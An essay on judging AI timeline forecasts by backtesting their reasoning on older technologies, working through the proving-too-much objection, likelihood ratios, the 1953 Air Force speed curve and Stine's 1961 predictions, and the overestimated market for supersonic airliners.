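# Testing AI forecasting arguments by what else they would have predicted

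## What it means for a forecasting argument to prove too much

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The estimates differ a lot. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put the central date in the 2030s, while a large 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047.

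An argument "proves too much" if the same reasoning, applied elsewhere, also leads to conclusions we know to be false. This traditional complaint is useful for testing forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Nobody can score the forecast dates yet, and no forecaster has a track record of predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues also warn that skill at short-range questions, such as next year's test scores, may not carry over to a question like this one. The reasoning behind the dates is easier to check, because most of it would apply equally well to aircraft or power plants, where we know how things turned out. If a way of reasoning about AI, applied to the aviation of 1960, leads to the conclusion that supersonic airliners would be common by 1990, we have grounds to trust it less when it leads to AGI by 2035.

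### The objection and its limits

Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) illustrates the idea with the argument that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. Nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, so by the same reasoning you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot. This kind of objection is attractive because it is quick, since the critic doesn't have to find the faulty step. Its weakness, as one reader commented under the essay, is that it shows there is a flaw somewhere but not where.

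One forecasting argument that proves too much commits what Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy", the assumption that whatever has doubled will go on doubling. A baby doubles its weight in about four months. If a 7.7-pound newborn kept doubling its weight every four months, it would weigh more than a trillion pounds after 37 doublings, a few months after its twelfth birthday. Marcus was criticizing a projection that the AI company Anthropic would take in $2 trillion of revenue in 2030, and the alarm over a graph from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on which the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling.

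The philosopher Mizrahi points out in *On Proving Too Much* that people who say an argument "proves too much" may be making any of three complaints. They may mean that it has a false premise, that its form is invalid, or that it gives its conclusion some support but not conclusive support, because a parallel argument gives the same support to something implausible. The third meaning suits forecasts best. People usually treat a steady trend as a reason to expect more of the same, not as a guarantee, and the baby example shows that this reason is weaker than it looks on the graph, though one counterexample can't settle how much weaker.

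A defender of the forecast can also deny that the two cases are parallel. *Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much* makes the general point that a parody may fail because of a premise the original argument doesn't share. We know roughly how big adults get, and we know that growth stops. To use the baby example against a trend in AI, a critic needs some reason to think that AI has a comparable ceiling and that the ceiling is near. Critics often get the second part wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that exponential growth must end, then collects cases in which analysts predicted the end too early. For example, United Nations forecasters kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and the rates kept falling.

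The defender can also accept the awkward conclusion. *One Man's Modus Ponens* takes its title from a philosophers' saying about this choice. Faced with a valid argument for a surprising conclusion, you can either reject a premise or believe the conclusion. Nobody will believe that a baby will grow to a trillion pounds, but if a critic objects that some method would also have predicted self-driving cars, the defender may well answer that self-driving cars exist. The objection therefore depends on whether the prediction in the comparison case was actually false.

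### Three forecasting methods as general recipes

To apply an AI forecasting method to another technology, you first have to restate it without reference to AI. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) sorts methods for forecasting any technology into judgment, extrapolation, models, and scenarios and simulations. The three usual ways of forecasting AI are a model, an extrapolation and a judgment, and none of them depends on anything specific to AI.

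An input-based method is the model. You estimate how much of some resource the goal needs, then work out when that much will be affordable. If the affordable amount doubles at a steady rate, the arithmetic is one line:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(amount needed ÷ amount affordable now)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goal needs 1,000 times more of some resource than today's budgets can buy, and that the affordable amount doubles every two years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the goal becomes affordable in about 20 years. If the estimate of the need was too low by a factor of ten, it takes about 3.3 more doublings, or nearly seven more years. For AI the resource is compute, the number of calculations used to train or run a system. The best-known model of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, bases the amount needed on estimates of the computing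 done by the human brain, which vary by several factors of ten. For a fusion reactor the resource could be money, or the size and strength of the magnets, and for a Moon rocket it could be thrust.

A benchmark-based method extends a trend in measured performance until it crosses a threshold, the level you have decided means "it has happened." The shape of the curve matters as much as the threshold. Suppose, in another invented example, that electric airliners need batteries that hold twice as much energy per kilogram as today's, and that this figure has lately risen by 7% a year. If it keeps growing by 7% a year, it doubles in a little over ten years. If it instead grows by the same absolute amount each year, doubling takes a little over fourteen. The recent data may not be enough to determine which pattern will hold.

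The National Research Council also warns that extrapolation can work well, but past data lose much of their value as a guide if the forces behind the trend change substantially. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 forum post, makes the same point with the example of a fast-growing company. If we extended Tesla's growth during its best years, the company would eventually account for all of world output. We don't believe that forecast because we understand what would stop the growth, which the chart doesn't show. A forecaster can answer by naming the driver ("the trend will continue because spending will continue"). This is a better argument, but a different one, and backtesting it requires checking whether a forecaster at the past date would have had equally good grounds for expecting the driver to last.

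In an expert survey, you ask specialists for dates or probabilities and pool the answers, usually by taking the median, so you don't need a curve. In the 1950s and 1960s, RAND developed an elaborate version called the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's forecasts and arguments, and can revise their answers over several rounds. The anonymity keeps a forceful colleague from swaying the rest. Any field with specialists can supply a panel, but in every field, small changes to a question's wording can change the answers a good deal.

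Evidence about these recipes has to come mostly from outside AI because the record within AI is short. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) cited work showing that extrapolation is effective for technology forecasting, but added that there was no evidence that this applied to AI. It recommended studies of forecasts made five to ten years ahead. AI forecasters have built up more of a record since then, but ten-year forecasts take ten years to check, and older technologies already have records that long.

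### Rules for a fair backtest

A backtest runs a forecasting method on the data available at some past date and compares the forecast with what happened. Investors backtest trading strategies, and they know how easy it is to fool themselves, because whoever designs the test already knows the outcome. Four rules keep most of this hindsight from influencing the test.

The test should fix a date and use only what a forecaster could have had that day. Hindsight can still get in, because a historian may have compiled the data series decades later and dropped the dead ends, or the metric may be newer than the forecast. METR introduced its time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% success, in 2025 and then traced it back to models from 2019, so nobody in 2019 could have extended that line. Old data need the same scrutiny as new data. The National Research Council's list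 of checks includes whether the data are complete and whether the people who supplied them had an interest in how others would read them, which is a fair worry about a manufacturer's performance figures. Expert surveys are harder to test than extrapolations, which can be redone as of 1965, because nobody can now poll the engineers of 1965 and the test needs a survey that someone ran at the time.

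The next rule is to name the metric and the threshold before looking at the result. Nearly every technology has several plausible measures of progress, and some level off while others keep rising. Jet airliners, for example, stopped getting faster while passenger numbers kept growing. Someone who already knows this can use real data to show extrapolation failing or succeeding, depending on whether they choose speed or passenger numbers.

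A hypothetical example shows why such a result is weak evidence. Suppose a technology has six reasonable metrics, and each independently has a 30% chance of having gone flat within twenty years. The chance that at least one went flat is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%, and the chance that at least one kept rising is over 99.9%. Someone who chooses the metric afterward can therefore nearly always make the method either fail or succeed, whatever its merits. Choosing the threshold afterward has a similar effect. If performance doubles every two years, a threshold eight times higher makes the forecast six years later, which is often enough to turn a miss into a hit.

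The third rule is to keep capability apart from deployment. Capability means the technology works once, while deployment means people use it widely and pay for it. Sarma and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI, and add a later stage at which the technology measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long or short. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

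In a backtest, this distinction determines what counts as a miss. If engineers forecast the date of a first flight, you score them on that date, even if the aircraft later lost money for every airline that bought it. Critics tend to count the commercial failure against them. If the engineers forecast fleets, a prototype isn't enough, though enthusiasts tend to accept it. The method may also be able to predict only one of the two. A trend in engine power is some evidence about whether an aircraft can fly at twice the speed of sound, but very little evidence about whether passengers will pay for the fuel or people on the ground will tolerate the noise.

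The last distinction is between events that come late and events that never come. A false forecast is a date or probability that a method would have given for an event that did not happen by then. If the event happens fifteen years after the forecast date, the method was right about where things were heading and wrong about the speed. If a trend that had been steady for years comes to a long halt or slows sharply, and the goal recedes, the method missed whatever stopped the trend, which is a worse failure. A tester can keep these cases separate by writing down a horizon at the start ("within 20 years of the forecast"), scoring against it, and recording separately whether and when the event came. A technology that hasn't arrived by 2026 may be late or may never come, so it should be recorded as "not yet."

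### What one false forecast is worth

Suppose a method fails a fair test because it would have predicted some technology by 1990 that never came. That failure would refute a method presented as infallible, but no serious method is presented that way. If a weather forecaster predicts rain and the day stays dry, you would still want to know how often their rain forecasts come true before you stopped listening.

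The number to look for is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a method gives "soon" for technologies that arrived than for technologies that did not. The table compares three hypothetical methods, each backtested on 20 technologies, 10 that arrived and 10 that stalled. All its figures are invented.

| Invented method | "Soon" among 10 that arrived | "Soon" among 10 that stalled | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
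|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| C | 9 | 9 | 1 | 50% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds you held before by the likelihood ratio to get the odds you should hold after. Suppose you think some new technology is as likely as not to arrive, so your odds are 1 to 1. If method A gives "soon," the likelihood ratio is nine in ten divided by six in ten, or 1.5. Your odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The same answer from method B multiplies your odds by 9, which raises the probability to 90%. With method C, the probability stays at 50%.

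Method C proves too much in the full sense because it predicts "soon" for practically everything. Its record on the technologies that arrived is excellent, so someone who looked only at those would think highly of it. Method A proves too much to a degree. Its six false forecasts count heavily against it, but it still deserves a little weight. Method B is very good, although it also made a false forecast.

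Your final probability also depends on your starting probability. If you gave the technology a 20% chance beforehand, "soon" from method A raises that to 27%, and "soon" from method B raises it to 69%. The answer "not soon" is also evidence. Method A gives it for one in ten technologies that arrive and four in ten that stall, a ratio of 0.25, which lowers a 50% chance to 20%.

A critic might test a method on three stalled technologies and find at least one false forecast. If the cases are independent, method A would produce this result about 94% of the time and method B about 27% of the time. The finding therefore counts against a method, but it is far from conclusive, because even the best method in the table would produce it more than a quarter of the time. Three false forecasts out of three would count for much more, since method A produces that result about 22% of the time and method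 B one time in a thousand.

Ten cases on each side is also a small sample. If method B had given "soon" for two stalled technologies instead of one, its ratio would be 4.5 instead of 9, and it would raise even odds to 82% instead of 90%. Any ratio based on a few dozen historical cases should carry a similar margin of error.

### Why fusion, supersonic travel and self-driving cars

Arguments about AI timelines often compare AI to fusion power, supersonic travel and self-driving cars. In each case, well-informed people publicly predicted dates, with measured progress to support their optimism, and the dates passed without the predictions coming true. These records make it easy to test an argument against the cases, but because the cases were chosen for their disappointing results, they can only provide examples of progress that stalled.

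Whether these technologies belong in the "stalled" column needs checking case by case. Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so supersonic passenger travel existed on a small scale before both the capability and the service were lost. Fusion has never sold electricity to anyone, yet the measured performance of fusion experiments improved enormously over decades in which the public mostly heard about missed dates. Companies now sell rides in driverless cars, years after the dates the industry first gave. If that counts as a late arrival, self-driving cars leave the "stalled" column and the arithmetic changes. Suppose two of method A's six false forecasts concerned technologies that arrived late. If those two count as arrivals, method A's "soon" forecasts cover 11 of 12 arrivals and 4 of 8 stalls. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to about 1.8,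 and even odds become 65%, although the method hasn't changed.

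## The Air Force speed curve of 1953

In 1953, staff at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research charted the highest speeds people had reached from prehistory onward. They extended the curve, and it reached orbital velocity, the speed that keeps an object circling the Earth, in late 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. In 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, extended the same curve further and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982."

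This is a benchmark-based forecast that uses top speed as the metric. The same curve produced both a famous success and an absurd failure, so we can ask how a careful forecaster could have told them apart.

### Drawing the curve

Stine, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, gave these points for the curve:

| Means of travel | Top speeds |
|---|---|
| On foot | 10 mph in 30,000 BC |
| Horse | 30 mph around 2000 BC |
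| Ship | 40 mph in 1800 |
| Train | 10 mph in 1830, 128 mph in 1905 |
| Aeroplane | 30 mph in 1903, 200 mph in the 1920s, 500 mph in the late 1930s, Mach 1 (the speed of sound) in 1947, Mach 2 in 1952 |

Some of the figures are imprecise. The fastest clipper ships of the 1850s logged about 25 mph, and no pilot reached Mach 2 until November 1953.

Stine noticed that the speed of each new kind of vehicle rose quickly, then levelled off near its practical limit. A faster kind soon followed, so the line through the record speeds kept getting steeper. By the early 1950s aeroplane speeds were starting to level off, and the next vehicle was the rocket.

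### The forecast for 1957

The Air Force date compares well with other forecasts of the time, some of which Stine's editor collected. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine's own guess at the time was 1967. The Air Force staff also made their forecast before there was an American space programme to extrapolate from. According to a declassified history from the NRO, the US agency that runs spy satellites, the programme began in 1954 and had little money until 1956.

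A forecaster who assumed steady exponential growth would have predicted orbital velocity decades too late. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, gives aircraft speeds that convert to 37 mph in 1905 and 755 mph in 1953. That is 4.3 doublings in 48 years, or one every 11 years. The Soviet news agency reported Sputnik's speed as about 8,000 metres per second, or 17,900 mph, in a text reprinted by Air Force Magazine (2007). Reaching that speed from 755 mph takes another 4.6 doublings, so steady growth would have reached orbital velocity around 2003. The Air Force staff's forecast was right only because they used a curve steeper than exponential.

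There are two reasons to discount the success, though. We know about the 1953 forecast from Stine, who described it more than three years after Sputnik. He also says the staff drew the curve to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should get moving, so they had a reason to favor an early date.

The forecast also depends on a change of metric, because everything in the table carried people and Sputnik didn't. Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit on 12 April 1961 (*Pioneers of Rocket Technology*, 1965), so for crewed vehicles the date of late 1957 was more than three years too early. If uncrewed objects count, the chart should include bullets and shells. A musket ball of the 1700s flew at around 1,000 mph, and the German army's Paris Gun fired shells at over 3,500 mph in 1918. The V-2 rocket of 1944 was about as fast, so the curve would have been nearly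 flat from 1918 to 1944. Broderick (1997), in the mailing-list post *STINE*, dismisses Stine's curves as lines "linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories."

### How a curve reaches infinity

With exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time, so the quantity is finite on every date, however large it gets. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the quantity can become infinite by a fixed date. For example, if the first doubling takes 16 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any finite number of doublings takes less than 32 years in total, so the quantity grows without limit as year 32 approaches.

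The simplest formula that behaves this way is

speed = C ÷ (T − t)ᵏ

where t is the current year, T is the year in which the curve goes vertical, and C and k are constants. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction, 1 − 2^(−1/k), of the time remaining until T. In the example above k is 1 and the fraction is one half.

Stine gave no formula, but checked the curve's shape by redrawing it on graph paper with a logarithmic speed scale, on which exponential growth makes a straight line. The curve still bent upward. We can fit an illustrative formula to Stine's dates: 30 mph in 1903, orbital velocity for crews in 1961 and infinite speed in 1982. This gives a k of about 4.8, so each doubling takes about 13% of the remaining time. The doubling time falls from 10.6 years in 1903 to 2.8 years in 1961. The formula gives about 181,000 mph for 1969 and passes the speed of light in 1979.

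Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had recently done the same thing with population. Their November 1960 paper in *Science* fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the curve's doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

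This curve did better than Stine's. Gibbs reports that its population figures stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. But birth rates had been falling since the 1960s. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, points out that the world took 48 years to go from two billion people to four billion, and another 48 to reach eight billion in 2022. So a curve can fit two thousand years of data, predict the next thirty fairly well and still be wrong about what happens after that. The data also don't fix very precisely when the curve reaches infinity. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a date around 2100, with a slightly different k, also fits the population figures reasonably well.

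If a curve on a chart reaches infinity at some date, the growth pattern has to break before then, but the curve doesn't show when or how. Von Foerster and colleagues drew roughly that conclusion and argued for cutting birth rates. Stine took the infinity as evidence that a scientific breakthrough was coming.

### Stine's other curves

Stine thought that all the important trends were heading for infinity before 2000, and applied the same reasoning to several of them.

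| Trend | Stine's forecast in 1961 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed speed | Near-infinite by 1982 | Record of about 24,800 mph, set in 1969 |
| Energy | One person controls as much as the Sun produces by 1981 | Nothing close |
| Fusion | Commercial "within a matter of years" | No commercial plant yet |
| Life expectancy | People born after 2000 live forever, barring accidents | They still die of disease |
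| Population | No room for everybody early in the 21st century | Eight billion people, with growth slowing |
| Computers | As many circuits as the brain by 1970 | At least 15 years late |

Only the forecasts for orbital velocity and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth, came true, and uncrewed vehicles had already reached both speeds when Stine wrote. Stine also forecast crewed orbit for 1961, but according to *PREDICTION*, a 1996 mailing-list post about the article, it came out in May of that year, after Gagarin's flight. Stine's method gave "soon" for every trend in the table, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. As far as we know, the Air Force staff made only the short-range forecasts, and Stine made the others.

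The forecast about computers is an early comparison of machines with brains. Stine put the number of neural circuits in the brain at four billion and thought engineers might match this by 1970, in one large computer or in many small ones linked together. This is a simple input-based forecast, with circuits as the resource instead of compute.

Neuroscientists now estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 21 times Stine's figure. If the number of circuits in a computer doubled every two years, that correction alone would delay the date by nearly nine years. Each neuron also has a thousand or more connections to others, and if those are the right thing to count, the delay would grow by at least another twenty years.

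Stine was also too optimistic about how fast engineers could build circuits. In 1964 Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that the semiconductor industry would be making 750 million logic gates a year about a decade later. At that rate, making four billion would take more than five years. The industry far exceeded this optimistic forecast, as Gordon Moore, the chip engineer behind Moore's law, later recalled in The Technium, but Stine's date was still too early.

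How late the hardware arrived depends on what counts as a "circuit." The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had about 16 billion bits of memory, which exceeds Stine's number if every memory cell counts. No single processor chip had four billion transistors until the early 2010s. Neither machine could do what a brain does. Stine asked whether such computers would think and left the question open. Matching the count gives a date for the hardware, but predicting intelligence from it requires a separate argument.

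### Where the speed records stopped

The fastest crewed aeroplane is still the X-15, an American rocket plane that reached 4,520 mph in 1967. The SR-71 spy plane set the official record for jets, 2,193 mph, in 1976. Reed describes in *Nothing Lasts Forever* how aviation progressed in other ways, as airliners got bigger, flew farther and used less fuel, but the Boeing 747 and Airbus A380 fly at subsonic speeds, like the Boeing 707 before them.

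Apollo 10 set the speed record for crewed spacecraft in 1969, when it returned from the Moon at about 24,800 mph. Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, reached 24,664 mph, which NASA officials put at 130 mph short of the record, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot*. Felton's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?* explains that NASA had expected to beat the record but chose a gentler re-entry after heat shield problems on the previous mission. The illustrative curve above gave about 181,000 mph for 1969, roughly seven times the speed Apollo 10 reached.

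Uncrewed probes kept getting faster. Felton reports that the Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in 2024 by swinging past Venus and falling toward the Sun. That is about 17 times the Apollo 10 speed, but still less than a thousandth of the speed of light. So a forecaster tracking uncrewed speed would have seen continued progress, but far less than Stine expected.

### Heat, fuel and money

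An engineer in 1961 could have raised several objections to Stine's forecast from standard textbooks. The most basic is that, by Einstein's theory of 1905, nothing can go faster than light, and getting close takes enormous energy. A 100-ton ship at 99.99% of light speed, an example Broderick uses, would carry as much energy as the world now uses in about a thousand years. Stine's energy curve predicted more than enough energy for this, but that forecast had worse problems. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so one person using the Sun's entire output on Earth would heat the planet two billion times as strongly as sunlight does. Stine saw that the energy would have to go somewhere, and asked the reader what we would do with it.

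For aeroplanes the trouble is hot air. Air that piles up against the nose of a fast plane heats up roughly with the square of the speed:

nose temperature = air temperature × (1 + 0.2 × Mach number²)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. In the cold air where fast planes fly, at about −56°C, this comes to 117°C at Mach 2, 334°C at Mach 3 and about 1,500°C at Mach 6. Aluminium is too weak for Mach 3, and Mach 6 is around the melting point of steel.

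Rockets avoid most of this by leaving the atmosphere, but they have to carry their own propellant. The rocket equation, which the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, relates top speed to the share of the rocket that is fuel:

top speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after burning)

Exhaust leaves a good chemical rocket at about 9,000 mph. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket needs a launch mass about 7 times its final mass to reach 18,000 mph, 55 times to reach 36,000 mph, and 22,000 times to reach 90,000 mph. An engineer who knew this would expect rocket speeds to level off too, not far above the speeds Apollo reached.

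An economist could have asked who would pay for more speed. In 1948 a panel of civilian scientists advising the US Defense Department concluded that a satellite was technically feasible but not worth its cost. Governments funded satellites after finding military and political uses for them. No comparable customer wanted crews to travel at 100,000 mph. A capsule falling back from the Moon hits the atmosphere at nearly the same speed whatever rocket took it there, which is why Artemis II came so close to Apollo 10's speed 57 years later. Crews will probably go much faster only if someone pays to send them farther, to Mars for example.

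Engineers have also been wrong about barriers. In a 1967 passage reproduced in *Conservatives*, F. H. Clauser wrote that people who check old forecasts find engineers too cautious, because the problems engineers face look so formidable that they imagine a natural limit ahead. Stine's example was that scientists in 1930 expected no controlled nuclear reaction before 2000, but physicists achieved one in 1942. The heat problem limits aeroplanes, but an engineer who used it in 1953 to rule out orbital velocity would have been wrong, because the next vehicle flew above the air. The speed of light is a different kind of objection because it applies to every vehicle, including those not yet invented.

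### Four years and twenty-one years

The 1953 forecast covered four years, and the next vehicle already existed. V-2s had flown since the 1940s, engineers could calculate what it would take to reach orbit, and the main obstacle was money. The curve supplied a date for something that was physically possible and that governments might soon fund. That date was better than most experts' guesses, but we can't tell from one correct forecast how much of it was luck.

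When Stine forecast twenty-one years ahead in 1961, there was no vehicle to follow the rocket. Stine admitted to having "no idea" how anyone would reach near-infinite speed, and took the curve as reason to believe that someone would. But the combined curve had kept rising only because a new vehicle had always appeared before the old one's speed levelled off. The curve can't be evidence that the next vehicle will appear on time, because the forecast already assumes it will.

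A forecaster could have checked this in 1961 by asking which vehicle would carry the trend forward, what would limit it and who would pay. The curve was some guide to timing when those questions had good answers, as they did in 1953, but without them the date of 1982 was worthless, however well the curve fitted the past. The failure didn't persuade Stine, who told Broderick in 1996, when asked about the old predictions, that science fiction was "STILL too conservative."

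## Supersonic airliners

By the mid-1950s fighters were flying faster than sound, and most people in aviation expected airliners to follow. Two supersonic airliners entered passenger service. Concorde, a joint British and French project, flew passengers at Mach 2, or about 1,350 mph, until 2003. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months in 1977 and 1978. Boeing designed a larger and faster American airliner, the 2707, but never finished a prototype.

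### How many aircraft the forecasters expected

Several forecasters wrote down how many supersonic airliners they expected airlines to buy.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | British government committee | 150 to 500 aircraft | Higher costs than subsonic jets at first, with better technology closing the gap |
| Early 1960s | US Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) | 500 by 1990 | Market estimate by the agency promoting an American design |
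| 1967 | Forecasts presented to an airline industry conference | 1,250 between 1972 and 1978 | Market estimates made while three designs were in progress |
| About 1980 | US Office of Technology Assessment | About 400 between 1990 and 2010 | Growth in long-distance travel, if the aircraft was economical and quiet enough |

The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, counting prototypes, and airlines flew 14 of them. Even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high, and the one from 1967 was about 90 times too high.

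People in the industry acted on these forecasts. FlightGlobal reports that the British Aircraft Corporation, which built Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250 of the aircraft. Joe Sutter, who led the engineering of Boeing's 747, had trouble recruiting because colleagues thought supersonic airliners would soon take all the passengers. Boeing made the 747's main deck wide enough for two shipping containers side by side because it expected the 747 to end up carrying freight.

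The last forecast in the table needs more careful scoring because it was conditional. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, expected sales of about 400 if someone could develop an economical and environmentally acceptable aircraft. Nobody did, so the forecast isn't false in the way the 1967 one is. But the main question was whether anyone could build such an aircraft, and the Office was guarded about that. It expected subsonic aircraft to dominate until at least 2000, and it estimated that designing a supersonic one and starting production would cost $7 billion to $9 billion, more than any one company could afford.

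### What the three methods would have given in 1960

Suppose a forecaster in 1960 looks 20 years ahead. The capability question is whether an airliner will carry passengers at Mach 2 by 1980. The deployment question is whether airlines will by then be flying at least 150 such airliners, the low end of the British committee's range.

The natural metric for a benchmark-based forecast is cruising speed. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 180 mph, the DC-6 of 1947 at about 310 mph and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 570 mph. Speed rose by a factor of about 1.7 in the first eleven years and 1.8 in the next eleven, or one doubling every 13 years. At that rate airliners would have reached Concorde's speed around 1975, and Concorde entered service in January 1976. A straight line through the speeds of 1936 and 1958 doesn't reach Concorde's speed until 2002. But that line gives 375 mph for 1947, well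 above the DC-6's speed, so a forecaster in 1960 had some reason to prefer the exponential curve.

As with the Air Force speed curve, the next vehicle arrived roughly when this curve predicted, but the later vehicles it predicted never came. Continuing the curve gives about 3,000 mph for 1990 and 20,000 mph for 2026, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit.

An input-based forecast could use engine thrust as the resource. The first British jet flew in 1941 on an engine with 860 pounds of thrust, and each engine of the 1958 Boeing 707 gave about 13,000. That is 3.9 doublings, or one every 4.3 years. Each of Concorde's engines gave about 38,000 pounds at take-off, another 1.5 doublings, so the formula gives a date of about 1965. An engineer in 1960 would have had to estimate the 38,000, but at this rate of growth an error of a factor of two moves the date by only about four years. Thrust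 did grow quickly, and General Electric eventually got 69,900 pounds from its engine for the 2707, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*.

Suitable materials were also available. In *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, the historian John Marion Bell (1974) puts the top speed at about 1,450 mph for aircraft with aluminium skins and close to 2,000 mph for those with titanium skins. The British committee recommended staying below Mach 2 so that manufacturers could use ordinary aluminium alloys.

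This list of inputs leaves out endurance. As of 1963 no aircraft had spent more than an hour at Mach 2, and a supersonic airliner has to do it for hours every day. Fighters of the time lasted about 6,000 flying hours, while an airliner needed at least 30,000. Concorde's engineers solved the problem, but they needed more than 5,000 hours of test flights, over three times as many as the 747 needed. This is one reason the date of 1965 was about ten years too early.

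The best substitute for an expert survey is what industry leaders said in public. In 1959 Robert Six of Continental became the first head of a US airline to call for supersonic airliners. In 1963 President Kennedy launched the American programme, and Bell reports that he and many others saw the aircraft as the "logical next step" in aviation. A poll of specialists in those years would probably have given a median date around 1970. It would also have hidden a minority who thought the airlines would lose money, because a median doesn't reflect the reasons for people's answers.

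So all three methods give "soon," and for Mach 2 they were right about capability to within about ten years. They would have done worse on the 2707, which was meant to carry up to 300 passengers at Mach 2.7 or more. The speed curve gives a date of about 1980 for that speed, but no airliner has reached it.

The methods differ more on deployment. Trends in speed and thrust can't predict deployment without the added premise that passengers always choose the faster vehicle. In Bell's account, people did assume this. Steamships had replaced sailing ships, cars had replaced horses, and each faster generation of airliners had brought in more passengers. This was reasonable evidence and a better basis for a sales forecast than engine power, but passengers hadn't had to pay several times as much for the extra speed of those earlier vehicles. The industry experts forecast deployment directly, and their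 forecasts were too high by a factor of ten or more.

### Why airlines bought so few

A supersonic aircraft produces shock waves, which merge on the way down into one at the nose and one at the tail. People on the ground hear them as a sonic boom. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *High-Speed Transport in Commercial Aviation*, the boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, over a strip often 50 miles wide. When the US government tested booms over St Louis in the early 1960s, 90% of the residents interviewed said the booms interfered with them in some way, and 35% found them annoying. In a longer test over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27% said they couldn't accept repeated booms.

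In the Oklahoma City survey, 73% of respondents thought they could learn to live with the sonic booms. But a national network of supersonic flights would have had to cross the homes of many millions of people, and if a quarter of them objected, that would have been a lot of angry voters. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, which left Concorde with the ocean routes.

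Supersonic flight also took roughly five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic flight. Concorde could devote only about 6% of its weight to passengers and cargo, compared with 20% for a 747. If its range had been 2% shorter, it couldn't have crossed the Atlantic.

Heavy fuel use also made the aircraft more vulnerable to rising oil prices. For example, if a subsonic airliner cost $100 per seat to fly, including $20 for fuel, a supersonic one that burned twice as much fuel per seat but otherwise cost the same would cost $120, or 20% more. If the price of fuel tripled, the costs would rise to $140 and $200, a gap of 43%. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a range for the minimum fuel penalty of an advanced supersonic design, and twice the fuel is the top of that range. Concorde's penalty was larger.

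Development costs also grew, from the £150 million to £170 million that the British and French governments expected in 1962 to about five times that by 1973. The original estimate, spread over 150 aircraft, came to about £1 million each, while the later figure comes to nearly £60 million for each of the 14 that airlines flew. The governments wrote off most of the cost and sold the aircraft to their own state airlines at a steep discount.

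Meanwhile subsonic flying got cheaper. Six had argued in 1959 that a supersonic airliner would cost two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet but produce more than three times as many seat-miles (one seat flown one mile). On those figures the purchase price per seat-mile would fall by about 17%. Six was comparing it with the jets of 1959, but by the time Concorde entered service its rival was the 747. The 747 had about four times as many seats and flew at a little over 40% of the speed, so it produced about 1.7 times as many seat-miles per hour in the air. Concorde's owners also couldn't keep it busy. In the early years British Airways flew each one for an average of 2.6 hours a day instead of the planned 7.5.

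In the United States, the Senate voted in December 1970 to stop paying for the 2707, and Congress ended the programme in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress and concluded that neither the economic objections nor the environmental ones would have been enough alone to end it.

That conclusion relies on politicians' explanations of their own votes, and the aircraft was already in trouble before the vote. Invention & Technology reports that its estimated weight rose from 500,000 pounds in 1966 to 675,000 in 1967. In 1968 Boeing gave up the swinging wings that had won it the contract. In late 1969, when the government demanded a quieter aircraft, Boeing replied that it no longer planned to put the 2707 into production. Without the vote, Boeing might have built a prototype, but probably not a fleet.

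### What people knew at the time

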